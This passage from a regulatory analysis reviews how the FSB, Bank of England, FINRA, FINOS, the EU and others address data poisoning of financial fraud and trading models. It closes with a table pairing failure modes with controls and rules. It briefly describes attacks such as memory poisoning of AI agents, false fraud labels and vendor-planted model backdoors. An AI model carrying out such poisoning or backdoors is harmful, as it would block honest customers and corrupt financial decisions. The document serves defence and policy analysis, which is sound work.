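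The FSB report advises firms to document where data comes from and every step that changes it, check its quality after preparing it, and keep watching for problems after release. It says these records help firms trace the cause of an error. A firm that can't inspect a vendor's data should assess the vendor's controls instead. The report also recommends including attacks on AI in cyber exercises. For AI agents, it warns of "memory poisoning", in which attackers plant malicious data in the stored knowledge an agent consults.

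The FSB accepts that a fraud model which is hard to explain may be worth using if it predicts better. That's reasonable in general, but it could lead banks to use complex models, which Jagielski and colleagues found easier to poison in a small group. The FSB suggests compensating controls for such models, including stress tests and a second model for comparison, and these would also help against poisoning.

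In its April 2025 report *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee treats data poisoning as a cyber risk that comes with firms' own use of AI. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, reminds them in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its rules are technology-neutral, so they have the same duty to supervise an AI tool as any other tool. The notice doesn't discuss data poisoning.

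The most specific description of data poisoning comes from FINOS, an industry group that develops open-source software and standards for finance. The entry in its catalogue of AI risks gives examples such as marking fraudulent transactions as legitimate, feeding misleading information to a model that learns continuously, and corrupting an outside feed of market data or credit references. FINOS warns that the effects may stay hidden until a major failure. The fraud examples all concern missed fraud, so a bank that used the entry as a checklist could overlook attacks that label legitimate transactions as fraud and make a model block honest customers.

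None of these texts creates a legal duty. The FSB says that its practices are a menu and not an international standard.

### Existing rules or new ones

The GFMA, which represents large banks and other capital-market firms worldwide, wants to rely on general rules. It told the FSB to keep its practices technology-neutral and avoid making them prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). Its members would pay for any new controls, so it has a financial interest in the outcome. The FCA has also said that it doesn't plan to write separate rules for AI.

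Their argument for general rules has some force. A general duty to keep data accurate covers a faulty chargeback file as well as an attack, and the faulty file is probably the more common problem. Attack methods change, so a rule that described today's methods could soon have banks checking for outdated attacks. The SEC was able to punish Two Sigma without an AI rule.

The EU took the opposite approach and wrote data poisoning into the AI Act, though only for high-risk systems. In the UK, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators in January 2026 for waiting to see what happens with AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests and clearer guidance on how consumer protection rules apply. Singapore is in between, with guidelines that are specific to AI but let firms decide how to meet them. So is the US Treasury's framework, which Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes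 its authors as calling "industry‑led". More than 100 financial institutions helped to develop it, so firms evidently object to detailed rules only when a supervisor can enforce them.

The best argument for more specific rules is that a bank can meet the general ones, such as those on outcomes analysis, and still miss data poisoning. Banks also have little reason to exceed the minimum when merchants and customers bear much of the cost of false positives.

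A useful rule could ask banks to test important fraud models on outcomes that staff have checked independently of the live data, and to report blocks by segment to someone outside the fraud team. It wouldn't have to mention poisoning. At the example bank, a trusted test set and a randomised control group would together cost far less than one blocked segment. The financial case is weaker for a small bank, where the checks cost nearly as much and there is less to lose. No confirmed attack is on record, so a supervisor would have to justify such tests mainly by the accidental errors they would catch.

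The following table matches the main ways in which data goes wrong with a control and the closest rule.

| What goes wrong | Control | Closest rule or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| An employee or intruder edits labels or stored prices | Restricted access, signed snapshots | DORA and New York's Part 500, both binding |
| False fraud labels block one segment | Tests by segment on a trusted test set | Sub-population tests in the MAS paper of 2024, not binding |
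| Unreported frauds enter the data as legitimate | Waiting for labels, a set of confirmed frauds | Outcomes analysis in the Federal Reserve guidance, not enforceable |
| Blocked payments return as fraud labels | Randomised control group | Article 15 of the AI Act, which doesn't bind fraud models |
| A vendor's feed is wrong | A second source, or a second model without the feed | DORA on suppliers, binding; MAS guidelines, with life cycle controls due by October 2028 |
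| A member of a shared fraud scheme sends a doctored update | Limits on each member's influence | General security duties under DORA |
| A vendor hides a backdoor in a finished model | Control over who trains it, records of training | Vendor validation in the Federal Reserve guidance, though testing may not find it |
| A trading model learns from false prices | Verified prices, position limits | RTS 6 and the market access rule for order limits; the Advisers Act for the duty to clients |
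| Honest customers are blocked and can't prove the error | Human review, analysis of complaints | PSD2, GDPR Article 22 for serious decisions, and the FCA's rule on root causes |
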